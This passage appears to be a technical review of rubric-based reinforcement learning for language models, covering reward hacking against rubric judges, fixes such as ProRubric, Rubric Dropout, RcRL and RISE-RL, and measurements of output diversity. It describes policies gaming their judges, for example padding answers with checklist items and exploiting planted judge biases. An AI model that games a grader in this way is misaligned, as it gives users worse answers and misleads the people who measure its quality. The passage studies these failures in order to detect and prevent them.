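Dierking and colleagues studied this effect with questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose one side. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all held-out questions, including those about work and family, which the training data did not cover. The models also favoured that side in open-ended answers. DPO and RL with a reward model had similar effects in the models where the researchers tested them.

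The experiment shows a second limit of the theory. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a preference learned on some questions spreads to others that no judge has scored. The experiment doesn't estimate how much variety ordinary fine-tuning removes, because its training data were deliberately one-sided.

The models also became worse at giving the opposite answer when the prompt explicitly asked for it. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested value. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to identify the matching answers, which restored much of their ability to follow the instruction and left their default preference mostly in place.

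## Training experiments: rubric scores against answer quality

The best policy under a KL penalty magnifies every difference in score, whether or not the difference reflects quality. A small fault in a rubric or its judge can therefore lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure doesn't. Researchers look for reward hacking by training a model on one score and checking its answers with another.

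### A training judge and an outside panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large model-generated collection. One judge supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same criteria, for evaluation only.

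In each domain, the researchers compared two training judges and kept all other settings the same. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper to run, matched the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, matched it on 92% in both domains. Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

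| Result | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected share of new credits, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Rejected share of new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| HealthBench score, best and final (21.4 before training) | 29.3 and 27.7 | 31.9 and 31.6 |
| Final answer length, medicine | 4.1 times the original | 2.8 times the original |

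GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end of training, but the panel's score for the same medical answers peaked about halfway through, and the HealthBench score fell after step 200. These declines are better evidence of hacking than the rising share of rejected credits. That share would rise in any run once real improvements ran out, because false credits would make up more of a smaller total. It rose by the same amount, about 25 points, for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't prevent the problem.

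The two training judges had performed fairly similarly in ordinary grading. On a test with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 out of 100 and GPT-4o-mini about 75. Training pushes the policy towards answers that the judge misgrades, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of its reliability during training.

The panel members also scored only about 80 on that test, so the panel can make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by automated graders, describes an experiment in which the trained policy also fooled the stronger outside judge and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing test. A panel of three judges from different companies is less likely to be fooled, but all three could still share the same errors.

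Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 false credits by type of error, which gave three groups of similar size. The judge accepted only part of a multi-part criterion, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. In the earlier rubric about the mother who hit her head, the first criterion requires the answer to recommend a medical assessment today and to explain that blood thinners make bleeding more likely. A lenient judge might give all 5 points to an answer that only recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

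Researchers can also plant a known bias in a judge and measure how long a policy takes to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed for this. *Checking the Checkers* reviews an experiment of this kind in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to exploit biases less related to the task.

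Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without a panel's scores. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The same test showed that the model needed little new skill. With the rubric in the prompt, the starting model already scored 0.75 out of 1 in medicine, more than any trained version scored without it.

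### What the rubrics left out

A careful judge can still reward a worse answer if the rubric ignores part of what makes an answer good. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, once with the rubric and once without it. On the 432 prompts where both comparisons produced a majority winner, the panel preferred the trained model on 373 when using the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 355 without it.

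The panel's separate ratings suggest why. On a 1-to-7 scale, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8, and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 9% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer far more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43% for the first group and fell from 52% to 50% for the second.

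The reversal may be somewhat exaggerated, because the instructions for judging without a rubric weren't neutral. The panel had to count false claims and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. On HealthBench questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, accuracy and things to avoid make up 22.5% of the weight. The policy never trained on these rubrics.

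The size of the loss also depended on the judge used in training. Overall quality in medicine, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. The better judge reduced the loss but did not eliminate it, so judge errors and gaps in the rubric both did harm. Mahmoud and colleagues could do only one training run for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

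### "My baby has a fever"

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a policy trained on rubrics responded to the message "My baby has a fever". Its answer was 10,900 characters long, several pages of text, and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One criterion required the answer not to bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. They measured coverage by its score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations. They measured appropriateness by its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

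DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this grading, and in a separate check it agreed with physicians almost as well as they agree with each other. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a drop in appropriateness of only 8 points on the same answers, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

The researchers then tested several explanations by changing one thing at a time.

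| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
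| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Length does not appear to explain the appropriateness results, even though trained answers were about four times as long as the originals. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter, but the policy still wrote the same kind of answer, and appropriateness stayed about the same.

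The researchers regraded the answers with GPT-5.6-luna, which ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the result wasn't due to a quirk of the evaluating judge. The regrading doesn't show what would have happened with a different training judge, and changing the training judge made a large difference in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

Fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers, without any RL, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training data alone didn't cause the fall. Each example was the highest-scoring of six answers on the rubric, so mild selection with rubrics did no harm here, unlike hundreds of steps of RL, which did a lot.

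A KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. At a β of 0.04, answers were nearly as short as before training and coverage barely rose.

### Points that make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the worse answers to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria compensate for a hard one. In the rubric about the fall, an answer that never recommends an assessment loses 5 points, but it can still earn 5 by listing warning signs and asking about the drug. A policy that often gets the main decision wrong can learn to earn the easy points instead.

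Before any training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer could change the score by chance.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. For each group, a language model describes what a good answer achieves and writes a failure clause that names a serious error, such as delaying urgent care. An answer earns the combined weight of a group's criteria only if it meets all of them and the failure clause doesn't apply.

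Suppose that the assessment and the warning signs form a group worth 8 points, and the policy recommends an assessment in 10% of its answers. Under a weighted sum, adding the warning signs always earns 3 points. In the group, adding them earns 8 points only if the answer also recommends an assessment, for an average of 0.8 points. If the policy recommended an assessment 90% of the time, the average would be 7.2 points. The reward therefore encourages the policy to complete a stage, and a single item from a stage it usually fails earns very little.

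Grouping can also produce the wrong score. An answer that leaves the mother at home gets no credit for including the warning signs, even though they matter most there.

The ProRubric policy answered "My baby has a fever" in 5,300 characters and met both physician criteria. Across the test, ProRubric recovered only about 40% of the lost appropriateness. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them did nearly as well, and so did adding one criterion that required the answer to stay in scope and suit the user. The result with the added criterion supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics had left something out. The researchers reasonably excluded that criterion from their method because it covers nearly the same thing the test measures, but the result still suggests that missing criteria and the weighted sum both contributed to the loss.

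Plain imitation of the example answers also scored much higher than ProRubric on appropriateness (66.3 against 36.8), with about the same HealthBench coverage. It did worse outside medicine, where the larger fine-tuned model lost 12 points on the GPQA-Diamond science test. Combining ProRubric with a KL penalty (β = 0.01) looked more promising than using either alone. The combination scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, and its answers were about half as long as those from ProRubric alone.

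### A run in which answers got shorter

Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. When Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model with their Autorubric toolkit, its scores rose and its answers became 33% shorter. Autorubric also judges each criterion separately and weights the verdicts, so scoring that way isn't enough by itself to make answers long.

The most likely difference is in what the criteria reward. RubricHub's medical rubrics have around 30 criteria per question, nearly all positive, and the starting model met only about a quarter of them, so it could gain a lot by adding material. A model that already meets most of the content criteria, or loses points for irrelevant text, has more to gain from cutting. A model that starts with wordy answers also has more to cut.

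Results in other domains fit this explanation. With the same weighted sum, appropriateness on a broader set of criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Naming a checklist item without discussing it earned 7.3 points in medicine but only 1.3 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved, since its rubrics also contain about 30 positive criteria.

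A better test would train the same starting model separately on each kind of rubric. It would also need a separate measure of quality, because the experiment with half the length limit showed that shorter answers aren't necessarily better.

### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked which of a judge's mistakes do the most damage. The best policy multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(R/β), so most of its output comes from the answers the judge scores highest. Errors among these top answers therefore affect most of what the policy writes, whereas ranking bad answers in the wrong order has little effect because the policy seldom writes them.

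To make this exact, they assumed that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the judge gives out the same set of scores but may assign them in the wrong order. The average true quality after training is then

∫ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / ( β · [exp(1/β) − 1] )

where u is the judge's score, q(u) is the true quality of the answer that gets it, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Under these assumptions, average quality is also the trained policy's win rate against the starting model. The table gives the win rates from this formula for three judges.

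| Judge's ranking | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 58% | 81% | 99% |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 57% | 79% | 99% |
| Top half in reverse order | 56% | 63% | 51% |

The second and third judges are wrong equally often. But the policy trained with the second judge keeps improving as optimisation gets stronger (a smaller β), while with the third judge the win rate rises and then falls back almost to chance. The training runs with GPT-4o-mini showed the same rise and fall.

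The model is simpler than any real judge because it always gives two equally good answers the same score. A judge that favours long answers would score the longer one higher.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a rubric should separate excellent answers from very good ones. The starting model rarely writes either, so they used answers from stronger models and refined each rubric in rounds.

1. Score all the candidate answers with the current rubric and take the top two.
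2. Have GPT-4.1 identify what distinguishes them.
3. Add that difference as a new criterion, or sharpen an existing one, and repeat.

Two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The refined rubric included a criterion that the answer say urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer met it.

Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on rubrics from each version of the procedure. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the released assistant built on the same base model.

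| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 30.0 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 29.1 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 31.6 |
| Four strong pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 33.5 |
| Four strong pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 35.1 |

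Better example answers and more rounds of refinement account for most of the gain. Drawing the answers from a variety of models added 3 points in health and 1 or less elsewhere. In longer runs, policies trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later than the others.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that the rubrics and the final judge would apply the same standard, but it means the win rates measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gain is more independent of GPT-4.1 because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

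The refined rubrics also remained poor at telling strong answers apart, which was their purpose. On pairs of strong answers, the initial rubrics gave GPT-4.1's preferred answer the higher score 40% of the time. Refinement with four strong pairs raised this to 49%, or 48% when the pairs came from varied models. Ties counted as errors, so these rubrics weren't necessarily worse than guessing.

### Rubric Dropout

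A policy can also exploit a rubric because the same criteria apply at every step. If a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies "well organised", training reinforces such summaries on every prompt that has the criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly drops a set fraction of each prompt's criteria at each step and computes the reward from the remaining criteria, of which there are always at least three. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

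The rubric about the fall has four criteria, so dropout could remove only one at a time. In about a quarter of the steps, it would remove the criterion about which blood thinner the mother takes. Answers A and B would then both get full marks, and the reward would no longer push the policy towards A, the answer the physician liked less. In the other steps, the reward would still favour A. Dropout also can't reward B for helping to persuade the mother, because no criterion mentions that.

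Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the models' answers to prompts from other datasets. Without dropout, Claude's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The next table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

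| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made little difference to the best score and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing to step 600 with dropout, especially in science. The method is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training. Results for the smaller models were less consistent. Dropping half the criteria didn't help the smallest model in medicine, and dropping 60% made the largest one slightly worse than no dropout. Each setting had only one run.

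Dropout needs no extra judge calls, because the judge already grades every criterion in a single call. In medicine, the score on the full training rubric stayed within about half a point of the ordinary run's score. Dropout adds one setting for the developer to choose.

A variant called Block Dropout drops near-duplicate criteria together. If two such criteria are instead dropped independently, each with a 50% chance, at least one remains 75% of the time and keeps rewarding the same behaviour. Block Dropout improved Claude's scores further in both domains and at every size, but someone first has to group similar criteria for the whole dataset.

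### Grading one answer at a time

These experiments can show that a rubric score no longer reflects answer quality, and those that change only the judge or the scoring rule can help locate the cause. Language models did the final grading in all four training studies. Three of the studies used RubricHub rubrics, so expert-written rubrics might fail less often or in other ways.

The quality tests also grade each answer separately, so a policy that sent every worried parent the same excellent reply, word for word, could get full marks from the outside panel and GPT-4.1 and on the physicians' criteria.

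Yang and colleagues come closest to checking for this. Late in science training, policy entropy averaged 0.295 without dropout and 0.347 with it, and the policy trained without dropout had started filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists. But higher policy entropy doesn't guarantee that whole answers differ in content.

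## Training experiments: rubric rewards and diversity

Yang and colleagues found that policy entropy stayed higher when the criteria changed from step to step. Two other studies from 2026 also changed how a rubric enters training and measured some form of variety. One tracked entropy and repeated phrases while a small model learned to write fiction, and the other had a language model compare whole sets of stories.

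### A rubric that grows during training

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction using 13 criteria, such as plot, character, pacing and originality. In their baseline, which follows Rubrics as Rewards, a judge uses the whole rubric to give each story a single score between 0 and 1. Their method, RcRL, replaces the scores with comparisons and introduces the criteria one at a time. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so RcRL needs no human ratings or stronger model.

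1. The policy writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. The judge compares the stories in pairs on a single criterion. A story's reward on that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.
3. The judge repeats this for every criterion now in use, and a program takes a weighted average.
4. Every 100 steps, the next criterion joins the list.

The newest criterion always gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With k criteria in use,

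weight of the newest = 1/2, weight of each earlier one = 1 / ( 2(k − 1) )

At step 450, for example, the newest of the five criteria, "show, don't tell", has a weight of 50%, and the other four have 12.5% each. A story that beats six of the seven other stories on the newest criterion and three of the seven on each older one scores 0.64. By the end, the newest criterion has a weight of 50% and the other twelve have about 4% each.

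Motwani and colleagues made originality the last criterion because they thought a model trained for novelty early would lose coherence. Three random orderings of the criteria gave mixed results. On one fiction test, their win rates over the starting model matched or beat the planned order's, but on another, two of the three did worse than the planned order, one by about 18 points.

Comparisons have a clear advantage over scores because their average can't reach a ceiling. In the baseline run, the training score climbed almost to its maximum while the win rate over the starting model showed no steady improvement. Once every story scores near the top, GRPO has little but noise to learn from. With comparisons, the average share of wins is always one half, and a trick that all eight stories use equally well gives none of them an advantage. But like ordinary GRPO, RcRL doesn't reward a story for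 being different.

### Entropy and repeated phrases

The next table gives policy entropy at the end of training as a fraction of its starting value, and a score for repeated phrases (lower is better).

| Training | Entropy, end ÷ start | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 11.5 |
| Fixed rubric, one score per story | 0.73 | 13.6 |
| Comparisons, all criteria from the start | 0.83 within 300 steps | – |
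| RcRL | 0.93 | 7.5 |

The policy trained with RcRL lost 7% of its entropy over about 1,300 steps. A policy trained with comparisons but without gradually adding criteria lost 17% in the first 300 steps, so adding criteria gradually probably accounts for much of the difference. Motwani and colleagues suggest that each new criterion changes what is rewarded before the policy has settled on one way of satisfying the earlier criteria.

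RcRL's entropy ended slightly below the starting model's, which suggests a little less variety, but its repetition score fell by about a third, which suggests more. The fixed rubric did worse on both measures, and some of its stories contained junk. One about a reporter called Clara Morgan has a run of meaningless symbols in its first sentence, apparently where her newspaper's name should be.

Motwani and colleagues also show why a model that trains on its own judgements needs some variety. Suppose the policy writes two stories and the judge picks one. On average, the pick improves quality by

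gain = (average difference in quality) × (judge's skill above chance)

If two stories differ in quality by 0.2 and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, the average gain over a random pick is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.5), or 0.05. When all the stories are equally good, the gain is zero and the policy can learn nothing more from its own judge.

The paper calls this first factor "quality diversity". It is variation in how good the responses are, not the variety that readers of machine fiction miss. Eight excellent stories have no quality diversity, even if their plots all differ. A policy could therefore keep everything RcRL needs to improve and still tell the same story every time, as long as some versions are clumsy.

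### One criterion, and then too much of it

The interval of 100 steps came from a separate test, in which Motwani and colleagues trained several models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. A judge then compared the models' stories with the starting model's, both on the trained criterion and overall. Performance on the trained criterion improved throughout, but overall story quality rose until about step 100 and then fell.

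The runs with GPT-4o-mini in medicine showed the same rise and fall, but over hundreds of steps and with about 30 criteria per prompt. The single-criterion runs declined sooner, probably because the policy had less to balance. The test raises a concern about the final phase of RcRL, when originality alone carries half the weight and no later criterion replaces it. That phase ends after 100 steps, about where the single-criterion runs peaked.

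### Quality with and without each part

Three annotators with professional creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from RcRL and one from the starting model. They preferred RcRL's story 70.5% of the time and were unanimous on 70.8% of the comparisons. They also found its stories more interesting and original (66.1%) and more creative (66.5%). Each judgement involved only one RcRL story, so the results can't show whether RcRL's stories resemble each other.

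GPT-5.2 compared RcRL against the fixed rubric on a test called FictionBench and preferred RcRL in 71.4% of comparisons. The annotators didn't make this comparison. The table below shows the results when Motwani and colleagues removed or added parts. The win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The Elo ratings come from Creative Writing v3, a public benchmark, with the starting model set at 1,000.

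| Training | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing v3 win rate | Creative Writing v3 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, one score per story | 57.5% | 61.1% | 1210 |
| Same, with criteria dropped at random | 65.7% | 55.4% | 1166 |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% | 1195 |
| Growing rubric, scores | 55.7% | 61.4% | 1357 |
| RcRL | 73.9% | 69.3% | 1577 |
| RcRL with a KL penalty | 50.5% | 55.0% | 1474 |

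Comparisons account for most of the gain in both win rates, and the growing rubric adds 1 to 4 points. The rubric's effect on entropy looks larger. It also matters more in the Elo scores than in the win rates, and it isn't obvious which of the two to trust.

The KL penalty erased the gain in the FictionBench win rate and most of the gain in the other win rate, but Elo was still much higher than before training. RcRL got its best results without the penalty, so its objective had no term to keep rare kinds of good stories from disappearing. A bonus for stories unlike the rest of the group also lowered the win rates.

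The judges disagreed on how large the improvement was. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred RcRL's stories to the starting model's in 59.2% of comparisons, yet gave them a slightly lower average rubric score (40.0 against 40.8). Rubric scores rose by 5 points with GPT-5.2 as judge and by 7 with DeepSeek V3.2. Claude's small drop may well be noise, but it is another case of a judge preferring the writing overall without scoring it higher on the rubric.

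RcRL also worked in medicine, with 13 general criteria such as factual correctness and appropriate uncertainty. It improved the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. Using scores instead of comparisons worked nearly as well, with a 13.4% improvement, probably because a judge can check a medical criterion more easily than it can rate a plot.

### Putting the rubric in the prompt

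RcRL changes the reward but still depends on the stories the policy writes, so it can't reinforce a good kind of answer that is too rare to be sampled. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to get such answers into the group by showing the policy part of the rubric. They call the method RuscaRL and compare it to scaffolding in teaching, where a teacher gives a pupil support and gradually removes it.

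Within each group, the prompt for the first answer contains the whole rubric, the prompt for the last contains none of it, and the others contain shares in between. With eight answers and the four criteria about the mother's fall, the prompts would contain 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 criteria. All the shares shrink towards zero as training goes on. The judge scores every answer on the full rubric. The update then raises or lowers the answer's probability under the original prompt, which contains no criteria, so that the policy learns to write high-scoring answers without them.

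The different prompts are meant to make the eight answers vary, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from. But this variety comes partly from the hints in the prompts, so it is weak evidence of how much the model's answers will differ when two people later ask the same question without hints. Zhou and colleagues report better results when the model gets several attempts and only the best one counts, but variety raises the score on such a test only when it leads to a better answer.

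Removing the hints can also disrupt training. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, reran RuscaRL with Qwen3 models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. In the two runs they describe in detail, the reward collapsed around step 100, when most of the hints disappeared, and recovered only partly by step 500. Their schedule cuts the amount of help from 92% to 8% of its full level in about 20 steps, so the policy had little time to adjust. In the writing run, entropy rose sharply before the collapse, but that exploration didn't lead to better stories. RuscaRL still improved HealthBench scores. Researchers often get weak results when they run a rival method as a baseline, although both teams here include people from the same company, Li Auto.

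*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by never removing the rubric. A small model writes five to eight criteria for each request, and the writing model receives them during both training and use. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench, a test of varied writing tasks, rose from 0.68 to 0.86. Unless the system writes a new list of criteria each time, all the answers to a request start from the same requirements, which could make their contents more alike.

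### Hints only for what the policy keeps missing

RISE-RL, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, gives fewer hints and keeps the hinted answers out of the GRPO group.

1. The policy writes eight answers to the plain prompt, and a judge checks them against the rubric. Ordinary GRPO trains on these.
2. For each criterion, a program multiplies its weight by the number of answers that failed it. The five criteria with the highest totals become hints.
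3. The policy writes eight more answers with the hints added to the prompt.
4. The judge scores these on the full rubric, and only those that beat the average of the first eight stay.
5. The hints are then gone from the prompt, and a separate loss raises the probability of the surviving answers under the plain prompt.
6. After a set number of steps (80 for writing with the larger model), the hints stop and ordinary GRPO continues alone.

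In the rubric about the fall, suppose four of eight answers miss the 5 points for recommending an assessment, and seven miss the 2 points for asking which blood thinner the mother takes. The missed points total 20 for the assessment and 14 for the blood thinner, so the assessment comes first.

The loss in step 5 gives more weight to tokens that the policy was unlikely to choose under the plain prompt. If p is a token's probability under that prompt, its weight is 0.1/(p + 0.1). A token with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.91, and one with 90% gets 0.10. This counters the tendency of rare good answers to fade from training, but only for answers that score well on the rubric.

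The next table gives scores on two writing tests. WritingBench uses criteria written for each request, much like the training rubrics, while Creative Writing v3 uses a general rubric for fiction.

| Training | WritingBench, 4B | Creative Writing v3, 4B | WritingBench, 14B | Creative Writing v3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.1 | 40.3 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| Imitating example answers | 66.4 | 33.0 | 73.3 | 60.6 |
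| Plain rubric training | 70.9 | 43.3 | 76.9 | 64.9 |
| RuscaRL | 56.8 | 38.7 | 62.5 | 42.8 |
| RISE-RL | 72.2 | 46.7 | 77.4 | 71.0 |

Plain rubric training raised the larger model's WritingBench score by almost 14 points but did not improve its fiction. RISE-RL improved both. RISE-RL uses more compute per step while it provides hints, but the smaller model still did worse with plain rubric training, even when that training ran long enough to use more total compute than RISE-RL.

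### How a model judged sets of stories

For the diversity test, Hou and colleagues had each version of the 4-billion-parameter model write six stories for each of the 32 prompts in Creative Writing v3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then compared the sets of six in pairs, without being told which version had written each set, and gave each pair a margin from −3 to +3, where 1 means "slightly more diverse". It did this three times, with the sets and stories in different orders. This is better than grading stories one at a time, because the judge can detect repetition across stories, such as four of the six opening the same way.

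RISE-RL's diversity score was 5.8% higher than the starting model's. The researchers converted average margins into scores between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no difference. The percentage compares two of these scores, so it doesn't mean the stories were 5.8% more varied. If the margins between the three models in the comparison are consistent with each other, a 5.8% gain corresponds to an average margin of only about 0.1. That margin would result if the judge rated RISE-RL's stories slightly more varied on three or four of the 32 prompts and saw no difference on the rest. With so few prompts, an effect of that size could easily be due to chance.

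The judge's instructions also limited the test to variety of expression: language, organisation, point of view, tone and imagery. The judge was not to expect different plots or themes. This is reasonable when a prompt fixes the plot, but it leaves out much of what makes stories feel alike. For example, six stories that all end with an estranged father's return could score well if their narrators sounded different.

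In a separate quality test judged by Claude Sonnet 4, plain rubric training worsened coherence and style relative to the starting model, while RISE-RL improved every dimension. The 5.8% figure is also relative to the starting model, so it doesn't measure how much variety plain rubric training lost.

The paper prints some stories in full, and they reveal more than the scores do. The prompt was to describe part of a day in a gladiator's life, without combat, and the meaning of his favourite weapon. In the starting model's story, the weapon is a sword that belonged to his father. After imitation training, the sword carries the weight of his father's death, and after plain rubric training, it belonged to his dead brother. The starting model's story and the rubric-trained model's story both have the scent of roasted lamb mingling with "the acrid smoke of burning olive oil", so that detail remained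 after training on thousands of graded answers. One story per model is only an anecdote, but it fits the theory that training preserves the starting model's habits when the rubric neither rewards nor penalizes them.

### Token entropy and different stories

In the RISE-RL experiments, entropy changed far more than judged diversity. While the larger model had hints, its entropy on writing rose from 0.9 to 3.5. If the figures use natural logarithms, that is like going from choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens at each position to choosing among 33. Entropy fell after the hints stopped, while the benchmark score kept rising. When Hou and colleagues kept the hints for the whole run, entropy stayed high, but the writing score dropped 2.8 points from its peak. The high entropy in that run may have reflected confusion as much as invention.

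The entropy figures are for the 14-billion-parameter model and the diversity test used the smaller one, so the two can't be compared directly. The entropy figures still make it hard to conclude much from RcRL's ratio of 0.93, since entropy reflects changes in wording as much as changes in plot.

Entropy within one prompt also doesn't measure sameness across prompts, which is a particular risk with RcRL because it scores every story on the same 13 criteria. The last criterion is an "unresolved mystery" that leaves readers curious. A model could learn to end every story on an unanswered question, whatever the prompt, and keep its entropy high by wording each question differently. Checking for this would require experienced fiction readers to read a few hundred stories from saved versions of the model and say which ones feel like the same story. Neither study tested its measures against readers'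 judgments in this way, and the models whose variety they measured were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

Neither study compared rubrics with a reward model, so they don't show which narrows the content of answers more. A fair comparison would start from one model, use the same prompts and the same experts for both rewards, and measure differences in meaning as well as wording. It would also put both rewards on a common scale. Larger scores act like a smaller β, so the reward with larger scores would otherwise appear to cause more collapse.

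## Measurements of released models at each training stage

Developers usually train a model with supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then RL. A finished model that keeps writing the same story could have lost its variety at any of these steps. Researchers need saved copies of the model from every stage to find out which step was responsible.

### Early results on summaries

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared models trained only to imitate example answers with models also trained with RL on human preferences. On summarisation, RL reduced variety by several measures, both among summaries of the same text and among summaries of different texts.

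A loss of diversity across prompts is harder to justify than a loss within one prompt, because summaries of different texts should differ. If those summaries become more alike, they must share something that didn't come from the texts, such as a stock opening or a fixed tone.

Kirk and colleagues' result depended on the task. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, point out that the study found no meaningful difference in diversity when the models followed general instructions. The study's comparison also began after supervised fine-tuning, so it couldn't measure any diversity lost before RL.

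Later studies attributed the loss of diversity to different training steps. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that found the steepest loss at DPO for narratives, at the reward step for other creative tasks, and at supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. None of this work separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data.

### Olmo 3 from base model to final release

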